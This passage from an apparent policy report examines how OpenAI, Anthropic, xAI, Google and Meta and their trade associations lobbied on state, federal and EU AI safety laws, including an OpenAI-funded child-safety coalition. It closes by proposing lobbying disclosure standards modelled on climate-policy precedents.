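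**OpenAI on SB 1047 and SB 315.** OpenAI's position on SB 1047 is easy to code because its letter to Wiener had "OPPOSE" in the subject line (OpenAI, 2024). Its reasons are harder to establish. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports that OpenAI argued that AI needed a clear federal framework and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". The Future of Life Institute, citing a Bloomberg article, reports instead that OpenAI objected to safety requirements such as third-party evaluations and incident reporting.

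How far OpenAI had moved by 2026, when it endorsed SB 315, depends on whose description of its 2024 letter is accurate. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes the company calling SB 315 "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws". In an opinion piece for the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, OpenAI described the yearly audits as the law's most significant step. By either description of the letter, OpenAI changed its mind about state legislation. If the institute's description is accurate, it also changed its mind about audits, which the letter did not object to by Wiener's account.

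*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) gives OpenAI's explanation of its position on state legislation. Lehane argues that a national law would be best, but that states can create a national standard without one by passing laws that mirror each other, which he calls "reverse federalism". He also warns states against taking on national security risks or highly technical reviews, so OpenAI's endorsement of these three laws is not a promise to support stronger ones. Gizmodo describes the same strategy as an attempt to make the patchwork of state rules as favourable to OpenAI as possible.

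Liability may explain the record better. SB 1047 would have made developers liable if they failed to take reasonable care, whereas SB 315 relies mainly on disclosure, audits and fines. The same spring it endorsed SB 315, OpenAI also backed another Illinois bill, SB 3444. Fortune (2026) reported that this bill would have shielded frontier developers from liability for causing the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have covered cases in which AI helped someone make or use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

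An OpenAI representative argued during the debate on SB 3444 that inconsistent state rules "could create friction without meaningfully improving safety", according to PPC Land. A spokesperson said the company liked the bill's approach because it focused on reducing the risk of serious harm. Anthropic opposed SB 3444, and its head of state government relations told Fortune that transparency legislation should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The choice of bills to track can change a company's record as much as the choice of codes. A tracker that followed only SB 315 would show the two companies agreeing in Illinois and would miss this dispute.

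OpenAI has continued to back state bills. Forkast reports that on 9 September 2026 the company endorsed four that were awaiting Newsom's decision, including SB 813 on independent risk assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. Newsom could still have vetoed them, so these endorsements are better evidence of what OpenAI wanted than its praise for bills that had already become law.

**Elon Musk and xAI.** Musk, xAI's chief executive, supported SB 1047 in a 2024 post on X, but the company took no position. The post could be counted as xAI's position because the company was unlikely to lobby against him. However, it did not require anyone at xAI to defend the bill to a committee or suggest an amendment.

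Compilers need a rule they can apply to every company. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped to found Leading the Future, the super PAC that supports lighter regulation, while Lehane says OpenAI doesn't directly fund any super PAC. Jack Clark criticised the RAISE Act in 2025 as Anthropic's head of policy, although the institute lists no company position on it. If Musk's post made xAI a supporter of SB 1047, Clark's remarks would make Anthropic a critic of the RAISE Act, and Brockman's work on the super PAC would be attributed to OpenAI. It is simpler to list personal statements separately and leave the company's entry blank, as the table does.

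xAI does take part in policy disputes, at least in court. It sued over Colorado's SB 24-205, a 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, and the US government joined the case on its side. Akerman, a law firm, writes that Colorado repealed the law before it took effect, partly in response to the lawsuit. A court complaint is an unusually reliable record of a company's position, because the company has to identify the law it objects to and state its legal grounds. This one concerned discrimination, however, so it can't fill any of xAI's six gaps on frontier safety.

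### What OpenAI asked of the European Union

At a US Senate hearing in 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the introduction of federal licensing and external audits for AI. A tracker relying on that hearing would have listed OpenAI as a supporter of strict regulation. In June of that year, *TIME* published documents obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests that showed what OpenAI had been asking for in Europe.

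According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, OpenAI had argued that foundation models, the general-purpose systems that other products run on, should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for specific uses. Under that approach, a hospital supplier that built a diagnostic tool on OpenAI's model might have had heavy duties under the AI Act, while OpenAI would have had few for the model itself.

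Someone who had heard only Altman's testimony would not have expected OpenAI's lobbying in Europe. Licensing regulates the model, and in Europe OpenAI asked to keep strict duties off the model. The two positions did not flatly contradict each other, because the EU's "high-risk" category was designed for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A company could reject that category for its models while accepting a licence for the most dangerous ones.

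In September 2022, eight months before Altman's Senate appearance, OpenAI sent EU officials the main paper that *TIME* later published. The institute dates the lobbying to 2023, when the public learned of it. A tracker should give both dates, because otherwise it can't show whether a company's private requests came before or after its public statements.

OpenAI's public position later moved towards its private one. In 2025 Altman told Congress that requiring government approval for AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

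Documents released by a public body are strong evidence, because the release confirms that officials received them and the company can't dismiss them as internal drafts. They don't prove that the request succeeded. The final AI Act puts duties on general-purpose models but keeps them separate from its rules for high-risk uses, so OpenAI appears to have got part of what it wanted. The documents alone can't show how much OpenAI influenced that outcome, since Google and Meta were pressing for similar limits.

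### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026, *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. It is the most detailed private lobbying document from a frontier developer to become public, and it came from the company with the strongest record of supporting safety bills.

The draft would have required outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. Hashim reports that evaluators could have certified themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never have set standards for them or defined what counts as a safe model. To block a model, the department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*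 (2026) puts the threshold for blocking at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, the same figures the state laws use. The draft would also have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but not child safety laws.

Safety advocates attacked it at once. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that without standards, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model might do to its developer and users, but not the harm from leaving it on the market. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that a law that removes state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

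Bullock's objection is especially awkward for Anthropic because the company had already endorsed SB 315, which requires independent auditors. The draft would have replaced that bill with a law under which evaluators vouched for themselves. However, the draft's evaluators would have had a bigger job, because they would have judged whether models were dangerous, while Illinois auditors check whether a company has obeyed the law and its own framework.

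Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. How much protection this would remove depends on whether a state court would ever issue such an order, which is far from certain. Hashim thought the bill as a whole was much too weak but preferred its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research to those in the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

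Anthropic first defended the draft bill. A spokesperson told reporters that it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot. Over the following weekend, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, gave a fuller reply, which *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see Anthropic's published policy framework written as a bill. The draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because Amodei's proposals for pacing AI development, from a September essay, were too new to put into legislative language. Cimino also conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and would change.

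By 20 October the dispute was general news. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described a company with a reputation for promoting safety that was now on the defensive, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Anthropic's promise to revise the text.

In November Amodei published his own principles for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for mandatory risk assessments and several measures that went further than the draft:

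| | Draft bill, published 16 October | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Third-party evaluators, who may certify themselves | Outside testing, and evaluators placed inside companies |
| Stopping a dangerous model | Commerce Department must persuade a federal court | Government power to block risky training |
| Pace of development | None of the September pacing proposals | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next |

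Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote on 1 December that the proposals had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Bullock complained that the company's leaders were good at making sensible statements about legislation, and that people now had to judge them by what they did. Amodei replied in a post on 7 December, in which he accepted responsibility for two mistakes: the team had packaged the text so that it looked like a complete bill, and the preemption clause was too broad. He also admitted that he had not read the draft. According to 凤凰网, he said he hadn't because it was never a serious attempt to pass a law, and that in a real campaign he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) adds that, by his account, the team had gone beyond its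 task.

Anthropic's explanations are fairly consistent, although "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" is hard to reconcile with a text that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later described as less than a first draft. Mowshowitz makes the better objection that a company circulating a bill tells legislators what it would accept, even if it would prefer something stronger, and that this offer can become the starting point for negotiations. The offices that received the draft could not have known that Amodei hadn't read it.

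The draft therefore belongs in a tracker as a position that Anthropic's staff put to Congress, not as proof that Anthropic would have opposed a stronger bill. The November essay doesn't establish what the company wanted in September either, because Amodei wrote it after the backlash. He may have asked for more because of the criticism, because his views on pacing had developed, or because he had wanted it all along. The next text that Anthropic gives to Congress would be better evidence than any of these statements, if outsiders get to see it.

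### How public-records requests could add to the evidence

Leaks depend on luck, but anyone can request public records. The *TIME* documents were released this way. EU institutions must release documents they hold, including letters from companies, unless an exception applies.

American public-records law is less helpful for finding companies' positions on bills. The federal Freedom of Information Act covers executive agencies but not Congress, so nobody could have used it to get Anthropic's draft from the offices that received it. It does cover the Commerce Department, which Anthropic lobbied in the second quarter of 2026. Illinois's public-records law covers both the legislature and the governor's office, but California's exempts correspondence with the governor. Anthropic's and OpenAI's letters to Governor Newsom are public because the companies or the press published them.

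Officials can also withhold trade secrets and much of their internal discussion. A company's letter about an audit clause should contain few trade secrets, but the company may still object to its release, and such disputes can take longer than a legislative session.

Registers can make these requests far more precise. A researcher can use the European Commission's list of meetings to ask for everything that OpenAI sent to a particular official in the month around a meeting. In the United States, quarterly reports at least show which agencies to ask. Compilers should also log the requests that produce nothing, because "No public position" is more informative if readers can see that someone asked the agencies for letters and they held none.

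## How trade associations and funded groups lobby for AI developers

Google DeepMind and Meta published no position of their own on several state safety bills, but industry groups with ties to them opposed those bills. Outsiders can read the groups' letters as easily as a company's, but they will find it much harder to work out which members supported the positions in them.

### How an association reaches a position

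A trade association is a group of companies that pay dues and share a staff of lobbyists. Commonly, the staff draft a position, members' policy teams comment on it, and a board or executive committee settles any remaining disputes. Companies usually let a position go out if they don't care much about it, but one that objects strongly may get it softened or stopped.

Members can disagree with their association for ordinary reasons. TechNet, a lobbying group led by technology executives, has a mixed membership. TechNet's *Member Announcements* lists the ticket seller StubHub, the fitness app Strava and the College Board, which runs the SAT exam, as well as AI companies such as Cohere. Few of these members would ever train a model large enough for a frontier safety law to apply. If TechNet sent a letter opposing such a law, readers could not tell from it whether the pressure came from the handful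 of members the law would cover or whether the rest simply dislike state regulation of technology.

In its federal filings, a trade association reports its total lobbying spending and the subjects it lobbied on, much as a company does. But the Lobbying Disclosure Act requires it to name a member only if that member gives more than $5,000 a quarter towards its lobbying and actively helps to plan, supervise or control the work. Even then, the association can usually leave the name out if its website already lists the company as a member.

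A US trade association's annual tax return is public and names its directors, but it doesn't show what each member paid. Members know more because they can't deduct the part of their dues that pays for lobbying, so the association normally has to tell them how large that part is.

It is easier to find out who sits on a trade association's board than what its members pay. Board seats matter because directors have more influence over the association than ordinary members do. TechNet, for example, has named Zoom's chief operating officer, Aparna Bawa, as its chair. A frontier developer whose executive held such a post would bear more responsibility for the association's lobbying than one that only paid dues.

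### Which developers belong to which groups

The links in the table vary in age and strength.

| Group | Ties to frontier developers |
|---|---|
| TechNet | OpenAI and Anthropic have joined; Google and Meta were members in January 2022 |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) | Google and Meta are members |
| NetChoice, a group for online businesses | Google and Meta are members |
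| AI Alliance, which promotes openly shared AI | Meta launched it with IBM |
| Tech:NYC, a group for New York technology companies | Google and Meta, then called Facebook, were founding members in 2016 |

The TechNet row draws on TechNet's announcements welcoming OpenAI and Anthropic, and on an older membership list cited by the campaign group Tech Oversight (2024). Four of the five frontier developers have therefore belonged to TechNet at some point. Companies can let a membership lapse without announcing it, so a tracker should give the date it checked each membership. CCIA's members are easy to check because it publishes a full list on its website.

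Meta helped create the AI Alliance, which ties it more closely to the group than paying dues would. ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* reports that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were absent from the launch, and suggests their earlier membership of the Frontier Model Forum as a possible reason.

Two more groups that come up in disputes over AI bills are BSA, which represents business-software companies such as Microsoft, and the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose corporate backers have included Google.

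### Associations against the California and Illinois bills

The best record of positions on California's SB 53 is the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), dated 11 September 2025. It lists the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opponents and Anthropic as a supporter. TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce had taken the softer position of "oppose unless amended". That position may have been out of date, because according to the analysis some groups might not have had time to respond to amendments published the week before.

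Those amendments were large. The analysis says that, "to address opposition concerns", legislators had narrowed the bill in several ways:

- They dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030.
- They raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.
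- They let developers keep their risk assessments of internally used models out of public view, with summaries going to the state in confidence.

The analysis doesn't identify which group asked for any of these changes. It also can't show that only opponents wanted them, since some supporters may have preferred a less strict bill.

The main dispute in Illinois the next year was over audits. In testimony on SB 315, NetChoice (2026) urged a legislative committee to oppose the bill or at least remove its audit provisions. It argued that compliance costs would fall hardest on start-ups and smaller companies. This is a weak objection to the audits, because the audit requirement applies only to large developers.

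Legislators tried to address some of the criticism. One complaint in committee was that nothing in the bill would stop a next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances as advocates say its only the first step* reports that amendments in May clarified who could carry out an audit, what it should include and how to protect confidential business information. The amendments also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028. Anthropic was among those whose recommendations and requests shaped them, along with the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans and Secure AI.

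TechNet still objected. On 20 May its representative, Ninia Linero, told the committee that the bill would require private actors to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards or certifications. Two days later the Consumer Technology Association sent a senator its concerns about SB 315 and other AI bills, warning against passing broad regulation at the end of a session without enough deliberation (CTA, 2026).

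After the legislature passed the bill, CCIA asked Governor Pritzker to veto it. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), dated 5 June, argues that no credible system for auditing frontier developers exists, and that auditors have no widely recognised certification standards, no licences and no oversight body. CCIA wanted Illinois to study first whether qualified auditors existed and what standards they would apply, and it cited laws in Virginia and Connecticut as models. NetChoice made the same argument more harshly in its own veto request, saying that developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk penalties of up to $3 million.

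The associations' concern about standards was reasonable, because an audit can mean very little if nobody has agreed what the auditor should check. Safety advocates later made a similar complaint about Anthropic's draft federal bill. But the first Illinois audits were not due until 2028, and waiting for a mature auditing industry could take a long time, since auditors have little reason to build a business before any client has to hire them. Crowell & Moring note that Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July, so the requests for a veto failed.

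CCIA asked for a veto of the whole bill, but its stated objections concern only the audits. It did not object to publishing safety frameworks or reporting incidents. A tracker entry of "asked for a veto, citing the audit requirement" would be fairer than "oppose".

### When members and associations part ways

The clearest public split between frontier developers and an association they had joined was over SB 315. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill by June 2026, while TechNet had argued against its central requirement in May. A researcher who attributed TechNet's position to its members would have misreported both companies' positions.

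Neither company appears to have criticised TechNet by name or resigned from it over the split. No frontier developer appears to have left a trade association over an AI safety bill.

Lobbying for the federal SANDBOX Act is a less certain example. Senator Ted Cruz proposed the Act in 2025 to let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework and the SANDBOX Act* includes TechNet and NetChoice. Meta is also listed under its own name, so its support is explicit. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are not listed. They may have disliked the proposal or been content to let an association speak for them.

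Joint letters further separate a company from the words sent to legislators. In March 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce led a group of organisations in writing to a state Senate committee to oppose SB 1047. CalChamber's *SB 1047 (Wiener) Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) argues that the federal government was already the right place to address the issue. OpenAI made a similar argument in its own letter five months later. The resemblance doesn't show that OpenAI was involved in the earlier letter, because preferring federal rules is one of the most common arguments against state technology bills.

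Meta has made no public statement on New York's RAISE Act, so the claim that it opposed the bill rests on what groups linked to the company said. Before repeating the claim, a tracker should check whether the group's own letter objected to the bill and how close Meta was to the group at the time. An objection from the AI Alliance would be fairly good evidence of Meta's view, since Meta helped start the group. An objection from Tech:NYC would be weaker evidence, because Meta was one of several founders and many other New York companies have joined since.

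### The child-safety coalition that OpenAI funded

Most trade associations at least publish a list of members. The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, a California group that campaigned for AI child-safety rules in early 2026, did not name its only funder on its website.

The coalition grew out of a dispute over a bill to restrict children's use of chatbots. OpenAI's lobbyists and major tech industry groups opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had co-sponsored the bill, then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. On 9 January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the two had agreed on a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required AI companies to use age checks,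 give parents more control and stop advertising aimed at children.

OpenAI's support for the measure was therefore public from the start. The state's campaign records also showed its link to the coalition. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form signed on 22 January, includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI" in the committee's official name.

The groups that the coalition approached often didn't know this. The *San Francisco Standard*, a local news outlet, broke the story at the start of April. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI...* relays its finding that OpenAI had paid for the entire coalition, and cites an earlier *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had pledged $10 million to promote the Act. Zukas (2026), in *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit From*, a post on a VPN company's blog, repeats more of the *Standard*'s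 details:

- In February, emails to child-safety groups described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in the small print of an attached flyer.
- By March the small print had gone too. The emails now asked groups to endorse a list of principles for AI child safety, and the coalition was trying to get the legislature to adopt its proposals.
- The coalition listed fourteen member organisations at its public launch on 17 March. Two resigned after learning who was paying, and a third first heard of the link from the *Standard*'s reporter.

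Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate political influence, told the *Standard* that the website met the "classic definition of astroturfing", which means presenting a company's campaign as a grassroots one.

OpenAI paid for the coalition that sought endorsements from child-safety organisations, but some retellings changed the story. Wilkins's article is headlined *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work*, but it describes child-safety organisations and doesn't show that OpenAI funded their work, let alone research. Gizmodo and Zukas also point out that Sam Altman has ties to a company that sells age verification and could profit from the rules. That is a real conflict of interest, but neither offers evidence that it influenced the campaign.

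OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo's request for comment. The closest it came to answering was two months later, in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), where it wrote that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI" and that advocacy groups should be honest about whom they represent and not use astroturfing. It promised to argue for its own policies "directly, transparently, and in our own name".

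The statement deals mainly with Leading the Future, an election-focused super PAC, and doesn't mention the coalition. *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026) reports that Brockman and his wife gave the super PAC $25 million. OpenAI wrote that, unlike many technology companies, it had not funded existing PACs to shape the public debate on AI. That may be literally true, because the coalition's committee was new and was not a super PAC. But readers wouldn't guess from it that OpenAI had been the only funder of a political committee in California.

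OpenAI has since lobbied for child-safety rules under its own name. O'Leary, the OpenAI vice president who had signed the January form, wrote to Newsom praising SB 1119 as "a strong framework for advancing youth AI safety". The company has also disclosed some of its funding for outside policy work. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) says that the company received more than 400 responses to its policy ideas and was reviewing possible grant recipients. Such grants could still influence what researchers write, but readers can take that into account if the recipients disclose the money.

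The coalition focused on child safety, so the episode is weak evidence of OpenAI's position on frontier safety laws and should barely affect its alignment score. It matters more for the disclosure score. Anyone could find the facts by searching California's campaign filings, but the people whose endorsements the coalition wanted had no particular reason to look there.

### Does a member answer for its association?

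OpenAI was the coalition's only funder, so it is reasonable to hold the company responsible for what the coalition asked for. A company that pays dues to a large association is much less clearly responsible for what the association asks for.

Critics of the companies can argue that a member knows what its association is asking for, since the letters are public, and keeps paying it anyway. A member that disagrees but says nothing also adds weight to those letters. CCIA told Pritzker that its members employ more than 1.6 million workers and invest more than $100 billion in research and development. Those figures cover every member, including any that wanted him to sign the bill.

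Companies can reply that they are buying a bundle of services and can't choose the parts. TechNet's *Our Story* advertises lobbying in all 50 states, federal lobbying expertise and relationships in Washington, among other benefits. Anthropic benefited from these groups in March 2026, when it was in a dispute with the federal government and there was talk of designating it a supply-chain risk. CCIA (2026) joined TechNet, BSA and another software association in a letter warning the White House about the consequences of giving an American company that designation. If Anthropic had resigned from TechNet in May over SB 315, it would have lost an ally in what was probably a more urgent dispute.

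The link between a trade association's position and any one member's views is also weaker when the association is large. CTA told Illinois legislators that it represents more than 1,200 companies, so its letter is hardly any evidence of what one of them thinks.

A company's membership in a trade association is weak evidence of what it wants from a particular bill, but better evidence of what it is willing to help pay for. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, but some of their dues may still have paid for the lobbyist who argued against the bill's audits. A tracker can record a company's position on a bill and its membership in a group that lobbied on that bill under separate codes.

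Other evidence can tie a company more closely to an association's request, such as a board seat, a large share of the funding, or the company's own lobbying for the same thing. One example comes from outside frontier safety. Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* cites a media investigation that found Microsoft and the trade group DigitalEurope had secured a provision in EU law that keeps information about data centres' environmental impact from the public. If Microsoft pressed for the provision itself, it can't say that its association acted without its involvement.

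No such evidence is public for Google and Meta on SB 315, and CCIA's position is not a reliable guide to theirs. The audit requirement would affect only a few CCIA members, likely including Google and Meta, and an association has little reason to fight a clause that the affected members don't mind. That suggests the two companies probably agreed with CCIA, but the same reasoning would have been wrong for TechNet, where OpenAI and Anthropic were among the few members facing audits and both backed the bill. The safest entry for Google and Meta is "no public position; CCIA and NetChoice asked for a veto", which either company could change by publishing its position on the bill.

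## What an AI developer should disclose about its lobbying

Google and Meta could publish what they wanted from SB 315, so that outsiders would not have to guess. Companies already have much of the information that registers and association letters leave out, such as which clause they asked a legislator to delete and how much they pay TechNet each year. The most detailed model for a disclosure standard comes from climate policy, where investors noticed that companies were promising to cut emissions while paying trade associations to fight laws that would require the cuts.

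### The climate standard

The Swedish pension fund AP7, BNP Paribas Asset Management and the Church of England Pensions Board developed the Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying and launched it in March 2022 after two public consultations. Chronos Sustainability's *New Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying calls on companies to align* (2022) gives the wording of the standard's 14 indicators. *Leading Lobbying Practices to Drive 1.5°C Policy Action* (Hodgson and Rembert, 2022), a guide from a coalition of faith-based and other investors, explains what a company should publish under each. A company that doesn't meet an indicator has to explain why, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Global standard on responsible climate lobbying launches*.

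| Group | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Commitment | 1. Commit publicly to lobby only in line with limiting global warming to 1.5°C |
| | 2. Apply this to every subsidiary, business area and country |
| | 3. Commit to taking steps so that its associations and coalitions lobby in line with the same goal |
| Governance | 4. Make the board responsible for overseeing climate lobbying |
| | 5. Make senior management responsible for it day to day |
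| | 7. Set up a process for consulting stakeholders about it |
| Review | 6. Check all direct and indirect lobbying every year |
| | 9. Publish a detailed annual review of its own lobbying and that of its associations |
| | 12. List every group it supports that lobbies on climate |
| | 13. Say what it pays each group and where it has a board seat or other active role |
| | 14. Assess how its lobbying has affected climate policy and its own plans |
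| Action | 8. Set out how it will deal with associations whose lobbying conflicts with the goal |
| | 10. Report the conflicts it finds and what it did about them |
| | 11. Create or join coalitions that lobby for the goal |

The standard's own headings differ slightly. ESG Today's *Investor Group Launches Standard to Assess and Guide Corporate Climate Lobbying* lists them as policy and commitment, governance, action, and disclosure.

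Indicators 12 and 13 would be especially useful for AI, because outsiders know little about what developers pay groups such as TechNet and CCIA. Some oil companies already publish part of this information. Hodgson and Rembert cite ExxonMobil, which listed every US organisation that spent some of ExxonMobil's 2020 funding on lobbying. The amounts included state and local lobbying, which federal law did not require the company to report. Shell published its board and committee seats, but its review covered only 36 of the hundreds of associations its companies belonged to.

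The benchmark is harder to transfer because AI safety has no agreed target like the 1.5°C goal. Governments wrote that goal into the Paris Agreement, and climate scientists can estimate roughly what it requires. If a company judged its lobbying against its own views, almost any lobbying would pass. Chevron's board committee, for example, reviewed the company's lobbying for alignment with "Chevron's positions and interests". An AI developer could at least use its published safety framework, which is more specific than its interests and which it can't quietly redefine. Outsiders can apply an external benchmark themselves once they know what the company asked for.

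Climate lobbying reports also show how far companies can be trusted to assess themselves. InfluenceMap, a think tank, keeps a database of companies' climate lobbying and checks their reports against it. Its *Corporate Disclosures on Climate Policy Engagement* (2024) credits the energy company Enel with a complete and accurate account of its positions on specific policies, with links to what it had told governments. BP had a well-organised web page that readers could filter by date, topic and jurisdiction, but it left out important evidence, and readers could not have known this from the page alone.

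Companies reported conflicts much more readily in their associations' lobbying than in their own. Unilever assessed 27 associations and reported that one conflicted with the 1.5°C goal and ten were only partly aligned with it. But InfluenceMap found that no company had identified a conflict in its own direct lobbying. The chemicals and energy company Sasol reviewed five of its own positions and reported no conflict. The food company Danone reviewed twelve and found all of them aligned, and in Danone's case InfluenceMap had no significant evidence to the contrary. A company's report that it found no conflict in its own lobbying is therefore weak evidence by itself. By December 2022, according to Hodgson and Rembert, only about half a dozen of the more than sixty companies with climate lobbying reports had hired a third party to audit them.

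### What other standards add

The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) writes voluntary standards for companies' sustainability reports. Its current standard on public policy, GRI 415, dates from 2016. According to The Good Lobby (2024), a Brussels organisation that rates such standards, GRI 415 covers political contributions and the main issues on which a company lobbies. A draft replacement (GRI, 2026) goes further. It would require a company to state its position in each policy area where it lobbies and report any differences between that position and its public commitments, in effect applying an own-commitment benchmark to itself.

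*Corporate lobbying impacts*, a briefing paper for the revision by Perez Ludena and Ozdemir, cites a 2017 InfluenceMap study of 50 influential companies in Europe and North America, which found that 35 had lobbied to delay or weaken climate policy. Nobody could have learned this from the companies' spending.

The draft is still too vague for frontier AI, because it requires companies to disclose policy areas, not specific bills. A developer could meet the requirement without mentioning SB 53, by listing "AI regulation" as an area, saying that it favoured sensible national rules, and giving the region as the United States. The template has columns for the type of official, the region and the money spent, but none for the bill or the date. Companies also don't have to use the standard unless they decide that public policy is one of their "material" topics, meaning those where they have the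 most significant impact. GRI took comments on the draft until April 2026, and GRI's *Topic Standard Project for Economic Impact* scheduled the analysis of those comments for the first half of the year.

The Center for Political Accountability, a US nonprofit, produces the CPA-Zicklin Index with the University of Pennsylvania's Zicklin Center. The index scores S&P 500 companies on how openly they report their election spending and how well they oversee it. Carroll, Pahlic and Freed (2025), in *2025 CPA-Zicklin Index Finds Strong Corporate Support for Robust Political Disclosure*, report that 112 companies, over a fifth of those in the index, scored 90% or more, up from 103 a year earlier. Detailed disclosure of election spending is therefore practical for a large business.

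Meta reached this top group in 2023, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2023), but it has published no position on the RAISE Act or SB 315. A company can account carefully for its political donations and still not say which laws it wants. The index also does not cover OpenAI or Anthropic, which were privately held in 2025 and so not in the S&P 500.

The Responsible Lobbying Framework (2020), written by a group of civil society organisations, assesses how an organisation lobbies, whatever its cause. It quotes the OECD's view that attempts to separate good advocacy from bad lobbying are "fraught with normative judgement". Its focus on conduct makes it a good model for a disclosure score. The framework applies to charities and campaign groups as well as companies, so advocacy groups that lobby for AI safety laws should be willing to publish the same information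 they ask developers to disclose.

The Good Lobby's *Scorecard Responsible Lobbying Framework* highlights some of its stricter requirements. An organisation must disclose the amount and nature of all its lobbying, including unpaid work by intermediaries. Its board should oversee its policy positions and lobbying by the associations the organisation belongs to. Lobbyists who break the organisation's rules should face substantial public sanctions, which no other standard that The Good Lobby examined requires.

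### What most standards leave out

The Good Lobby (2025) compared 27 reporting standards, ratings and sets of principles in the second edition of its tracker. It scored each on 30 questions worth 200 points in total. The average score was 36%, up from 31% in 2023. The Responsible Lobbying Framework scored highest, with 139 points. The European Union's reporting standard on business conduct, the only one of the 27 that The Good Lobby classes as a legal requirement, got 95, and GRI 415 got 66. The comparison didn't include the Global Standard on climate lobbying or the CPA-Zicklin Index.

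The most striking omission was that none of the 27 considered whether a company had a procedure for challenging, and if necessary leaving, an association whose lobbying contradicted the company's principles. Few required companies to publish their positions. Most focused on direct lobbying and neglected issue advertising, sponsored research and campaigns that mobilise the public, although these can cost more than conventional lobbying. They also paid little attention to how boards and managers control a company's political activity.

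These omissions matter for AI. A standard limited to direct lobbying would have missed both TechNet's testimony on SB 315 and OpenAI's child-safety coalition.

The Good Lobby's list of questions is more useful than its total scores. A standard earns 10 of the 200 points for requiring companies to publish their lobbying positions and 3 for requiring a procedure for leaving an association, so it could omit both and still score 187. Another 23 points rate how the publisher runs the standard, such as whether it makes its method public. That is fair to rate, but it doesn't measure what a company would have to disclose.

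### What developers publish now

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish some of what they tell officials, such as OpenAI's summary of its 2025 letter to Governor Newsom and Anthropic's letter to him about SB 1047. Both companies also explain their general policies at length in essays and proposals.

AI developers have been more open about their general views on AI policy than about their specific requests, such as the wording they want in a law. OpenAI's 2022 paper for EU officials and Anthropic's draft federal bill, for example, both reached the public through journalists.

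If OpenAI regularly published a list of its lobbying requests and payments, outsiders could check whether it was keeping its promise to argue for its policies openly and under its own name.

### Eight fields for an AI disclosure standard

A disclosure standard for AI developers can take most of its parts from these precedents, but it has to make developers report their lobbying on each bill, and much sooner. Climate standards rely on annual reports. State legislators rewrote SB 53 in the weeks before they passed it, so an annual report could have appeared months too late for anyone to respond.

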